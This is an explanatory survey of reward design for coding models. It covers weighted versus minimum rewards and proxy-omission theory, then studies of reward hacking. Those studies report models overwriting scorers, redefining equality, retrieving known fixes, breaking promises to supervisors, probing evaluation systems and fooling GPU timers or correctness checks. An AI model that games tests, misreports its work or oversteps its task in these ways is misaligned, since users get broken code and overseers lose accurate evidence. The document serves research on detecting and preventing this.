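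Suppose the model can write three programs for a task, with these scores for correctness and speed:

| Program | Correctness | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0 |
| Fast | 0 | 1 |
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If correctness has weight w and speed has weight 1 − w, the careful program scores w, the fast one scores 1 − w, and the balanced one scores 0.45 whatever the weights. Either w or 1 − w must be at least 0.5, so the careful or the fast program always outscores the balanced one. As w rises past 0.5, the best choice switches directly from the fast program to the careful one.

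Neither of the other programs beats the balanced one on both measures, so it lies on the Pareto front of single programs. But it lies in a concave part of the front, where no weighted sum can select it. If it scored 0.55 on both measures instead, any w between 0.45 and 0.55 would select it. Adding hints through potential-based shaping doesn't help, because this leaves the front unchanged, as Mannion and colleagues proved.

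Using the lower of the two scores as the reward, instead of a weighted sum, would favour the balanced program, which would get 0.45 while each of the others would get 0.

The effect of such a rule depends on whether the designers apply it to each program or to averages. A model that alternates between the careful and the fast program averages 0.5 for correctness and 0.5 for speed, which beats the balanced program on both. Someone who compared only these averages would therefore choose alternating. But a user who needs a program that is both correct and fast would never get one, because half the programs would be wrong and the other half slow. If the designers take the lower score for each program and then average, alternating earns 0.

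### How strong incentives draw effort from unmeasured tasks

Designers often can't measure every quality they want, although each quality discussed so far has had a score. Economists have studied the same problem with employees. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward designers to contract writers, because neither can specify everything they want in terms the other side will follow.

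In a 1991 paper, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Suppose a programmer will work eight hours a day for a salary and doesn't mind how the time is divided. The employer can count the tests a program passes but can't measure how easy it is to maintain. On a flat salary, the programmer will spend four hours on passing tests and four on maintainability if asked. If the employer adds even a small bonus for passing tests, the programmer earns the most by spending all eight hours on tests, and does so. If the program's value is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other, it falls from 16 to 0.

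Holmström and Milgrom showed that in such a case the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus. This holds only if the two tasks compete for the same effort and the programmer would do some work without a bonus. If clean code were easier to get right, the tasks would support each other, and a bonus for tests could improve maintainability too. Holmström and Milgrom also recommended grouping tasks into separate jobs, so that strong incentives for easily measured work don't draw effort from work that is hard to measure.

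Unlike the programmer, a coding model gets no salary and doesn't choose how to spend its day. Its habits at the start of training take the place of the programmer's willingness to work without a bonus, and the KL penalty helps preserve them. At the exact optimum of training with a KL penalty, two programs with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had at the start. So if documented and undocumented programs pass tests equally often, rewarding tests alone leaves the amount of documentation unchanged. Documentation declines if documented programs tend to score lower, for example because comments push a response over a length limit. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, so unmeasured habits can also drift as a side effect of other changes.

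### When omitted qualities get worse without limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. A machine maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

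The paper first proves that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the machine could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People care equally about its advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four values can't add up to more than 100. Suppose each value starts at 4, for a total of 16, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The system first uses spare resources to raise those two to 5.8 each, which brings the total to about 19.7. To raise them further, it must reduce diversity and well-being. It ends with 7.1 for each measured value, 0 for the other two, and a total of 14.1.

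The loss in this example is limited because the omitted values cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, suppose that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or arbitrarily bad. Then fully optimising any proxy that omits something will make the outcome arbitrarily bad, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The supposition holds, for example, if each attribute's value and cost are independent of the others and extra units become worth less and less relative to their cost.

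Several of these assumptions fit code only partly. The amount of documentation can't fall below zero, although false comments are worse than none. Security fits better, since a single flaw can expose every user's data. Caps on response length and the size of the model also limit resources, but not every quality uses them up. A clear variable name takes about as much space as an obscure one. The theorem also assumes that the machine optimises the proxy fully, whereas developers stop training early and penalise large changes.

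A quality left out of the reward can improve anyway, as it did in Liu and colleagues' coding results. The version with two rewards gave no credit for running without errors, yet under GRPO the share of programs with errors fell from 27.8 to 7.0 percent on Codeforces problems, and it also fell on the other three benchmarks. A program that crashes can't pass its tests, so rewarding passed tests also reduced errors. Comments don't affect whether a program passes, so this result offers little reassurance that documentation won't suffer when it is left out of the reward.

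The theorem is therefore most useful for identifying dangerous omissions, which are qualities that take resources from the measured ones, contribute nothing to them and can become very bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that small enough increases in a partial proxy improve the overall outcome if the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most and the machine doesn't waste resources. Designers would then have to revise the proxy as circumstances change.

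### Is a single number enough?

Researchers disagree about whether a single number can represent several goals. *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposed that maximising a reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. A robot rewarded for keeping a kitchen clean, for example, would need to see, handle objects, plan, and understand the people who make the mess. The paper argues that one number can represent a weighted combination of goals, and that designers don't need a separate reward for each ability.

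Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Scalar reward is not enough*. They argued that some goals need a separate reward for each objective, partly because weighted sums miss compromises like the balanced program. Keeping the objectives separate also lets an agent adapt when people's priorities change, without relearning from a new total. They thought that powerful agents maximising a single number would be a safety risk even if they could be built.

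In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues asked which tasks a reward can express if it depends only on the current state and action. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of complete runs. For each, they proved that there are tasks no such reward can express, and they gave efficient methods for finding a suitable reward when one exists.

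Suppose a model formats two files and must indent both with tabs or both with spaces. Its state records only which file it is working on. A reward that makes all-tabs and all-spaces optimal must make either choice optimal in each file, so mixing them is optimal too. The problem disappears if the state also records the earlier choice. A language model's state is all the text so far, so a reward at the end can depend on whether a whole program is consistent. But a reward that scores each program separately can't make variety across programs necessary, because always writing the best-scoring program gets at least as high an average score as any mixture.

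The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues asked what a maximiser could learn from a suitable reward, and they left open how to find one. For the coding model, a single number can express more than a weighted sum can, since a gated score or the lower of two scores is also a single number. The objection about changing priorities still applies, because designers who want faster code next year must change the reward and train again. Designers also can't tell from a rise in the total whether programs became faster or merely gained more comments. GDPO falls between the two positions, because it normalises the scores separately but combines them into one number for each program before it updates the model.

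## What happens when code is rewarded for passing tests?

A reward gated on passing tests encourages correct code only as far as the tests measure correctness, and a model can learn to pass them without solving the task.

### What a test suite measures

A test runs a program on one input and checks the result against an expected answer. A test suite is a set of these checks, so it covers only a small sample of the inputs the program might receive. A program that is wrong on 1 percent of inputs will pass 20 randomly chosen tests about 82 percent of the time, but it will pass 300 such tests only about 5 percent of the time, so a long suite catches most accidental mistakes.

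These figures assume that the program's errors are independent of the choice of test inputs. The assumption fails for special-casing, in which a program checks for the tested inputs and returns stored answers. If the model has seen the tests, such a program can pass 300 of them as easily as 20 and still be wrong on every other input. Hiding the tests helps, but some coding tasks show the model the expected outputs and then let it try again.

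A model that works as an agent, running commands and editing files, may be able to change the tests or the software that scores them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, doing this in METR's evaluations. On a programming-contest task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success. On another task, it redefined equality so that any output appeared to match the correct one. Extra tests don't catch this, because the altered scorer marks those as passed too.

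A model can also pass tests by finding an answer that already exists. When METR asked o3 to write a fast program, o3 found the correct result that the scorer had already computed and returned it, while also interfering with the timer. Many coding tasks require the model to fix a known bug in an old version of a real software project. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that later versions contain the fix, so an agent that can reach them can copy it. The copied code may be correct, but it is weak evidence that the model could fix a bug nobody had fixed before.

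Copying known fixes can account for a large part of a model's score on coding tasks. In June 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had another model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, without showing the auditor which attempts had passed. The auditor judged that 63 percent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known fix, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026). When Cursor blocked access to the project history and the web, the score of its own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent.

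Sometimes the tests themselves are wrong. The benchmark paper *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) identifies nine problems whose tests contradict the instructions. Some tests accepted only one arbitrary answer, and others could require a zero where the instructions asked for positive integers. A program that follows the instructions can fail these tests, so a model may have little chance of passing unless it stores the expected outputs or changes the tests. Models hacked much more often on these problems than on the others.

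### How often do models do this?

METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies about 30 percent of runs. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually did it in every run. The main explanation METR suggests is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

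The true figures could be higher. On RE-Bench, METR's staff inspected unusually high scores and then read every run on the affected tasks. HCAST scores can't exceed 1, so high scores don't stand out, and METR instead had another model flag suspicious runs for people to check. METR tried both methods on an older model's runs and found five cases in total, but only two were caught by both methods.

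The boat that circled for points had no information about its designers' wish for it to finish the race. By contrast, when METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its planned exploits followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently said that its exploit was what the user wanted.

METR also changed the prompt on one task and ran each version 20 times. With the original prompt, o3 planned a reward hack in 80 percent of runs. The rate was again 80 percent when METR asked it not to cheat, 70 percent when METR asked it not to reward hack, and 95 percent when METR asked for methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance, but none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial reason to cheat, yet METR knows of only one comparable case among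 them, although they also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

Deciding whether a run counts as cheating can be difficult. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) was designed to remove that judgement by altering the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions must fail, so any program that passes has violated them. Five models cheated at rates from 39 percent for o3 to 76 percent for GPT-5. These tasks had no honest way to succeed, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the models would cheat on ordinary work. A model might also treat the tests as a better guide than the instructions to what the user wants, although it should then report the conflict.

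The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked for cheating in its own evaluations, in which models try to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. A language model searched the record of each run for such attempts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the results for five models, with 475 runs each. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, and AISI treats them as lower bounds.

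AISI had accidentally made one of these exercises impossible. The model attempting it set off a security alert by running code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against weaker security.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, looked for attempts to cheat in an environment where the answer could not leak. The 20 tasks came from three large software projects, including Linux, and did not overlap with public benchmarks. Gui blocked the network, removed later versions from the project history and let the models read files but not change them. Eight models from Chinese developers, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, each tried every task three times.

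Nearly every model tried to find the answer. Typically, a model began by working on the task honestly and started searching when it got stuck. It looked first for later versions of the project, then in the version-control system's internal storage, and finally across the rest of the disk. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model searched for the answer. The two exceptions, correcting a malformed email address and adding a file-type label, were among the easiest tasks by Gui's difficulty measure.

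Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. That account fits one DeepSeek model's reasoning, which included the point that benchmarks often copy a project at an earlier version and that the fix might still be present. But Gui had no access to the models' training, and a model could also have learned this from text about benchmarks. Some of the acts Gui counted, such as looking for another copy of the source code, could be part of honest work. The results also show only whether a model did something in at least one of its three runs, not how often.

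Claude Opus 4.8 almost never cheated on Gui's tasks. Gui flagged it only for inspecting installed packages on a task about a faulty build, which is ordinary engineering, and concluded that recent Claude models no longer had the problem. Cursor's audit found the opposite for the same model on public tasks whose fixes it could access. The two studies used different tasks and tools, so each result may be right for its own setting.

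The studies also count different things, so their rates can't be ranked against one another:

| Source | Models | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o3 | Runs with a reward hack that reviewers confirmed | 0.7% on HCAST, about 30% on RE-Bench |
| *ImpossibleBench* | Five models | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | 39% to 76% |
| AISI | Five models | Runs with an attempt to break a cyber task's rules or scope | 7.8% to 14.1% |
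| Gui | Eight models | Tasks on which any model searched for the answer | 18 of 20 |
| Cursor | Claude Opus 4.8 | Successful runs that retrieved a known fix | 63% |

These differences may also explain why researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Stronger models generally cheated more on *ImpossibleBench*, but AISI found no clear trend, and Rogero cites a third benchmark, SpecBench, on which more capable models hacked less. A stronger model can find more exploits and solve more problems honestly, but only the exploits can raise its score on impossible tasks.

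### Does reinforcement learning cause it?

GRPO reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems the model can't otherwise solve. Suppose the model writes eight programs for a hard problem. Seven genuine attempts fail, and one program that stores the test answers passes and gets an advantage of 2.65. If six of the genuine attempts had also passed, the exploit's advantage would have been 0.38, one seventh as large. When a test contradicts the instructions, programs that follow the instructions always fail, so exploits get all the reward. This could help explain why cheating is concentrated on hard and faulty tasks, although none of these studies tested the explanation.

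In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They built eight settings, three of them involving code, in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one setting, the model has to complete several tasks, including summarizing an article, but the article's file is empty. The checker looks only at the format of the answers. The model has gamed the specification if it invents a summary and doesn't mention the empty file. Two other settings give the model three attempts at a programming problem with one incorrect test.

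The researchers tested four pairs of open models. In three pairs, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1, developers had trained the second model from the first using reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model exploited the settings 56 to 170 percent more often than the first. In the fourth pair, from the OLMo family, the increase was 32 percent. Its first model had already learned from other reasoning models' outputs, and the later training combined reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization.

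Across the pairs, the rate rose by an average of 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. The larger rise in coding is consistent with exploits carrying over from training, since all four of the later models were trained on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable rewards. But part of the rise reflects ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell whether training had rewarded exploits directly or had produced a general style of reasoning that finds them.

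More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models tested at different reasoning levels cheated more at the high setting than at the low one, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. The two Claude models in this test cheated at or near their highest rates with no reasoning.

Faulty training tasks are probably part of the cause. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's own account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which attributes the model's special-casing partly to reinforcement learning that had rewarded it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that Redwood Research trained on coding tasks without checking how they reached their solutions. Both learned to edit the test files. Fixing one fault may leave others. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked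 some of the routes its agents used to reach GitHub, a code-hosting website, the agents tried other commands to get around the block.

A model trained on tests it can exploit doesn't always learn to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to hack using reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily in supervised training, where a model imitates examples.

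Models can also learn to exploit tests through supervised training. In *Countdown-Code*, a small test environment, a model can either solve a mathematics problem or tamper with the test. Models learned to tamper from supervised training in which as little as 1 percent of the examples did so. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen the habit, but it cannot reward an exploit that the model never produces. The evidence therefore suggests that reinforcement learning can cause this behavior, depending on the starting model and on faults in the tasks.

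Instructions can reduce the behaviour if they name the exploit. For example, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to store test answers, or not to send rating links only to selected customers. The rate of exploitation fell for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low, but the improvement was smaller in the programming settings. The researchers point out that users would rarely know which exploits to forbid. METR's general requests not to cheat had almost no effect on o3.

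### Does reward hacking spread to other behaviour?

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also start to misbehave elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). They taught their models about certain exploits, either in the prompt or by training on invented documents. They then trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the exploits worked, and tested the models on unrelated tasks.

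According to Rogero's summary, models that learned to reward hack deceived, disrupted monitoring and sabotaged safety research drastically more. Training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a check that used only conversations would have missed what remained.

The Anthropic researchers had more success with inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed. The model still learns to use the exploit, but because it is following instructions, the reward no longer reinforces disobedience. Developers can also still see which of their tasks are exploitable. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why the method works and have found gaps in it, and that the Anthropic team recommends it only alongside other defences.

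The original experiment used Anthropic's private models and training tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce it at AISI with four open models, two Olmo and two GPT-OSS. They made programming-contest problems vulnerable to three exploits. When the prompt described the exploits but asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to do so in most versions of the training. When only the invented documents described the exploits, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did.

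The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The researchers summarised it with a score that averages six evaluations. One version of Olmo 7B scored 12.8 percent, among the highest of all the models, but most of that came from one evaluation, Frame Colleague, on which it misbehaved in 65 percent of cases. Its rates on the other five were 5.5 percent or less. In one set of runs, misalignment in the larger GPT-OSS model fell.

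For two of the four models, training on the invented documents alone raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found with its own model. Some of the later misbehaviour may therefore have come from reading about reward hacking rather than practising it. Other reinforcement-learning runs on GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, without such documents, have produced models that often hack rewards but show almost no wider misalignment. Anthropic's finding shows that reward hacking can lead to wider misalignment, but whether it does may depend heavily on the model and on how it first learns about the exploits.

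Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting but agreed, in reply to a reader's comment, that low rates of misalignment and wide margins of error made it hard to conclude much from those experiments. A larger KL penalty unexpectedly made the model more likely to write reasoning towards an honest solution and then submit an exploit anyway. They suspect that this made wider misalignment less likely, perhaps because the model had memorised the exploit instead of reasoning about it.

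### Does the model follow the grader or the user?

Training on tests could also teach a model to pay attention to whatever scores its work. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that serves the grader behaves identically to one that serves the user, so the researchers put the grader's rewards and the user's wishes in conflict.

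They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that OpenAI's graders prefer one coding style, such as single quotation marks, and that users prefer double ones. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote programs for the same tasks, and the researchers calculated

gap = (rate of single quotes when graders prefer them) − (rate of single quotes when users prefer them)

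A positive gap means the model follows graders more than users. Because the documents say graders and users want opposing styles, the model can't be choosing the graders' style because it assumes users want it too. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model had learned to please, but on three of four sets of tasks it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model slightly favouring graders.

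They then applied the method to four snapshots from an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of graders grew during training, whether the opposing preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps between those three changed much less. The gap in favour of graders grew clearly on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

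A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed that tool to finish the task. The documents described graders as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, or the reverse.

| Snapshot | Promises broken when graders reward completion | Promises broken when graders reward honesty |
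|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap widened from 16 to 78 percentage points, and also widened on a second task about falsifying reports. It widened for Redwood Research's two reward hackers too. On one coding style, the average gap in favour of graders rose from 33 to 86 points for GPT-OSS-120B and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than editing those files.

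The o3 snapshots came from a single training run and were not the model that OpenAI released. The invented documents also described dilemmas much like the promise task, and training on them may have changed the models in other ways. At the early snapshot, for example, training on either version of the documents reduced promise-breaking below its original level, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty in general. These problems make the size of any single gap uncertain, but they are less likely to explain why the gap grew between snapshots, since the researchers used the same documents each time.

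### What a low measured rate leaves out

The measured rate of cheating is a proxy for how often a model cheats in real use. It covers only the exploits that the evaluators made available and could recognise. Suppose a model cheats in 10 percent of runs and a monitor catches four out of five cases, so the measured rate is 8 percent. Its developers then train it until the measured rate is 1 percent. If that training doesn't affect the cases the monitor misses, the model still cheats in 3 percent of runs. The measured rate has fallen by seven eighths, but the monitor now misses two out of three cases.

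METR warns that penalising the cheating a monitor catches also rewards cheating it can't catch. The same concern applies to penalties on written reasoning. Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable check either. In AISI's tests, models that had attempted to cheat described the action as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. When Højmark and colleagues stated the graders' preference in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. Someone who read only the code would have concluded that the model put users first. Similarly, the late o3 snapshot broke promises in 9 percent of runs when it expected graders to reward honesty and in 87 percent when it had learned the opposite, so an evaluator who saw only the first result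 would have had no indication of the second.

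## What happens when code is rewarded for speed?

Running time seems ideal to reward because a machine can measure it without a judge, and it separates programs that all pass the same tests. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls it "a uniquely clear reward signal" for code that runs on graphics processors. Rewarding speed could also help because training models on correctness alone hasn't made their programs reliably fast. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 test on real software projects in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote correct changes 81 percent of the time but achieved only 4.1 percent of the speedup that experts did.

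In one set of experiments, simply adding running time to the reward barely made programs faster and sometimes made more of them fail. Ordinary tests finish too quickly to separate good programs from mediocre ones, other processes on the machine distort the timing, and a wrong program can be very fast.

### Short tests and noisy timing

The programming-contest problems that Chambon and colleagues used for training came with tests that took 0.088 seconds on average, and 95 percent of the tests finished within 0.145 seconds. When tests run this quickly, a delay of 50 milliseconds can hide a real difference between two programs or create a false one. Small inputs also hide bad algorithms, since a slow sorting method takes about as long as a good one on a list of ten items. The researchers therefore generated 352,740 tests with larger inputs and kept 1,302 problems on which human solutions differed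 enough in running time to be worth ranking.

One experiment tested how far noise could move a result by repeatedly timing unchanged programs with the usual local setup, in which the machines that train the model also run its code. Each time, the program was ranked against human solutions to the same problem. Over 425 reruns on 23 problems, the same program's best and worst ranks were 41 percentage points apart on average.

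That figure compares the extremes of about 18 reruns per problem, so two ordinary runs would usually differ by less. The standard deviation was 11 points, still enough to push many programs across a threshold such as the fastest 30 percent. The reruns also took place outside training. During training, the model's own workload would compete for the same processors.

The researchers moved the timing to a separate service that gives each program its own processor cores. In repeated measurements there, the standard deviation was about 3 points. The service's speed still drifted over time, so they re-timed human solutions to correct the older human timings. Without the correction, the drift alone worsened the average rank of a set of generated programs from 48 to 68, where 100 is slowest.

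### Ranking programs against human solutions

A running time of one second may be fast for one problem and slow for another, so Chambon and colleagues score a program by its speed relative to human solutions. They rank its running time on each large test, average those ranks, and compare the average with those of the human programs. A program counts towards the top-30% score only if it is correct and its average rank places it among the fastest 30 percent. If a model writes 20 programs for a problem, of which 12 are correct and 5 of those are fast enough, the problem contributes 60 percent to the correctness score and 25 percent to the top-30% score.

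Before using these ranks in training, they tried a naive reward based on seconds. In its simplest form, it is

R = c − d/10

where c is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, and d is the average running time in seconds, up to a limit of 10. A correct program that takes 1 second earns 0.9, and one that takes 10 seconds earns 0. By this formula, which appears in the paper's appendix, a wrong program that stops almost instantly also earns about 0, the same as the slowest correct one. The main text describes the reward differently, with credit for speed going only to correct programs. In either version, most real improvements are worth very little. Cutting a running time from 0.2 to 0.1 seconds adds 0.01.

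They trained Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and measured the percentage of its programs that met each standard:

| Training | Correct | Correct and in top 50% | Correct and in top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original tests | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary, enriched tests | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| Naive speed reward, large tests | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 |

Better tests alone account for most of the naive reward's apparent gain. Its top-half score is 3.7 points higher than that of ordinary training on the original tests, with almost the same correctness. But it is only 1.1 points higher than that of ordinary training on the enriched tests, and correctness is 3.8 points lower. By the paper's estimates, two runs of the same training can differ by about 2 points on either score, so the 1.1-point gain could easily be chance, while the loss of correctness probably isn't.

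### Combining correctness and speed

Chambon and colleagues then used the human rankings in the reward itself, counting a program as fast if its average rank across the tests was in the top 30 percent. They compared several ways of combining this measure of speed with correctness. The middle columns show the reward for each kind of program, and the last two show the 7B model's scores after training.

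| Reward | Correct, fast | Correct, slow | Wrong, fast | Wrong, slow | Correctness score | Top-30% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined pass-or-fail | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 46.2 | 19.1 |
| Gated | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 47.6 | 17.8 |
| Additive | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 35.8 | 15.1 |
| Speed alone | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When only speed is rewarded, a program that exits immediately without solving anything can run faster than every human solution and earn the full reward. Correct programs are at a disadvantage because they have to solve the problem, and the model stopped producing them.

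The additive reward is a weighted sum of correctness and speed, so a wrong but fast program earns as much as a correct but slow one. In groups with no correct program, the model can learn only to write faster incorrect programs. Training with this reward gave a correctness score 11 points lower than ordinary training on the enriched tests.

Both the gated and the combined reward give every wrong program −1. Correctness held up under the combined reward, even though it gives a slow correct program no more than a wrong one, because a program can't earn the reward for speed without also being correct. The small differences between the two rewards are within the variation between training runs, so the experiment doesn't clearly favour either.

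A strict reward leaves fewer groups with any difference to learn from. Early in the 7B model's training, 40 to 50 percent of groups could have identical rewards, so the researchers sampled more programs per problem to compensate. With CWM, a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, the number of wasted batches fell slightly compared with ordinary training. CWM often solved easy problems on every attempt, so rewarding correctness alone gave it nothing to learn from, but its programs still differed in speed.

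A speed requirement can also be too strict. In one variant, the time limit for each test was the time achieved by the fastest 30 percent of human solutions on that test. Halfway through training, the model's correctness score was 31.0, compared with 41 to 43 under two other speed rewards. The fastest times on different tests may come from different human programs, so there may be no single program that meets every limit.

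### Why pass-or-fail beat finer scores

When the researchers kept the gate but gave correct programs a continuous reward for speed, the top-30% score fell from 17.8 to 12.7, even though a finer score seems to offer the model more information. They attribute the drop to timing noise. Every random delay slightly changes a continuous reward, but under a pass-or-fail rule, delays matter only for programs near the threshold.

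The size of the speed incentive probably matters too. With the continuous gated reward, a correct program in the middle of the human range earns 0.5 and one at the 30 percent mark earns 0.7, while a wrong program earns −1, so fixing a wrong program raises the reward far more than speeding up a correct one. When the researchers halved the range available for speed, the top-30% score fell further, to 10.4, and correctness didn't improve. A combined reward that sorted speeds into ten bands but used the whole range from −1 to 1 scored 18.6, almost as high as the pass-or-fail version. In other runs, which based the reward on time limits instead of ranks, pass-or-fail had a clearer lead over ten bands, 17.4 to 13.6.

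GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. When the programs in a group are all correct and equally fast, their rewards differ only because of random delays, and this division would magnify those differences. Chambon and colleagues therefore left it out of all their speed training.

The additive reward harmed CWM much less. It gave a correctness score of 68.3 and a top-30% score of 31.0, compared with 70.2 and 30.9 for the combined reward. CWM already solved about 70 percent of the problems, so probably fewer of its groups contained a fast wrong program and no correct one. A weighted sum may therefore look safe in tests on a strong model and easy problems, then fail on harder problems.

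### More very fast programs, and more very slow ones

An earlier project, *Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025), trained a 3-billion-parameter model to revise existing programs. Each prompt gave the model a program and its measured time and memory use, and asked for a more efficient version. The reward was a weighted sum of scores for format, correctness and relative improvement. Before weighting, halving the running time earned 0.46, and turning a failing program into a passing one earned 1.

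On 300 test problems, the share of programs that failed fell from 72 percent for the original model to 38 percent after training and several rounds of revision. The share that ran faster than every human solution rose from 0.67 to 8.00 percent. But the share that passed and ran slower than every human solution also rose, from 0.33 percent (1 problem) to 7.33 percent (22 problems).

Some of that rise could come from problems the original model couldn't solve at all, since a failing program doesn't count as slow. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because an untrained 7-billion-parameter model that failed about as often as the trained one was slower than every human on only two problems. Du and colleagues attribute the slow programs to wider exploration, which they had encouraged by removing the KL penalty. They mainly compared training methods, not forms of reward, so the result doesn't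 establish that adding the scores together was the cause.

### Programs that fool the timer

Even accurate timing on an isolated machine can mislead if a program does work that the timer doesn't measure. Li and colleagues found this when they trained a model to speed up 250 GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics processors. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at the same time. Of the model's 250 programs, 82 created extra streams, and the benchmark's timer could stop before the work in them had finished. This produced a reported 18-fold speedup, although the calculations ran no faster than before.

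Requiring correct output doesn't help here, because the program can still produce the right answer. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, makes the processor finish all outstanding work before the clock stops. It also checks that the program hasn't replaced the timing functions. Some programs had exploited the way the timing loop repeats the same calculation, so the benchmark runs several correctness checks with random inputs and clears the processor's cache before each timed run.

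Other exploits target the correctness check itself. In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced a system that it said could make common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times faster. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user had examined the system's kernels and found that some were bogus. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana apologised, made its evaluation more robust and began revising its results. The system used an evolutionary search over programs written by language models, so selecting hard for measured speed can find such exploits even without reinforcement learning.

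A model can also avoid the optimisation task entirely. *Kevin* (2025) describes a small model that copied the existing library routine instead of writing a kernel. As with other exploits on hard problems, the copies were probably the only outputs that earned a reward when the model's own kernels failed. A stronger model rewrote only the simple operations and left the computationally intensive ones to the library. The developers then gave zero reward to any program that used the library's operators.

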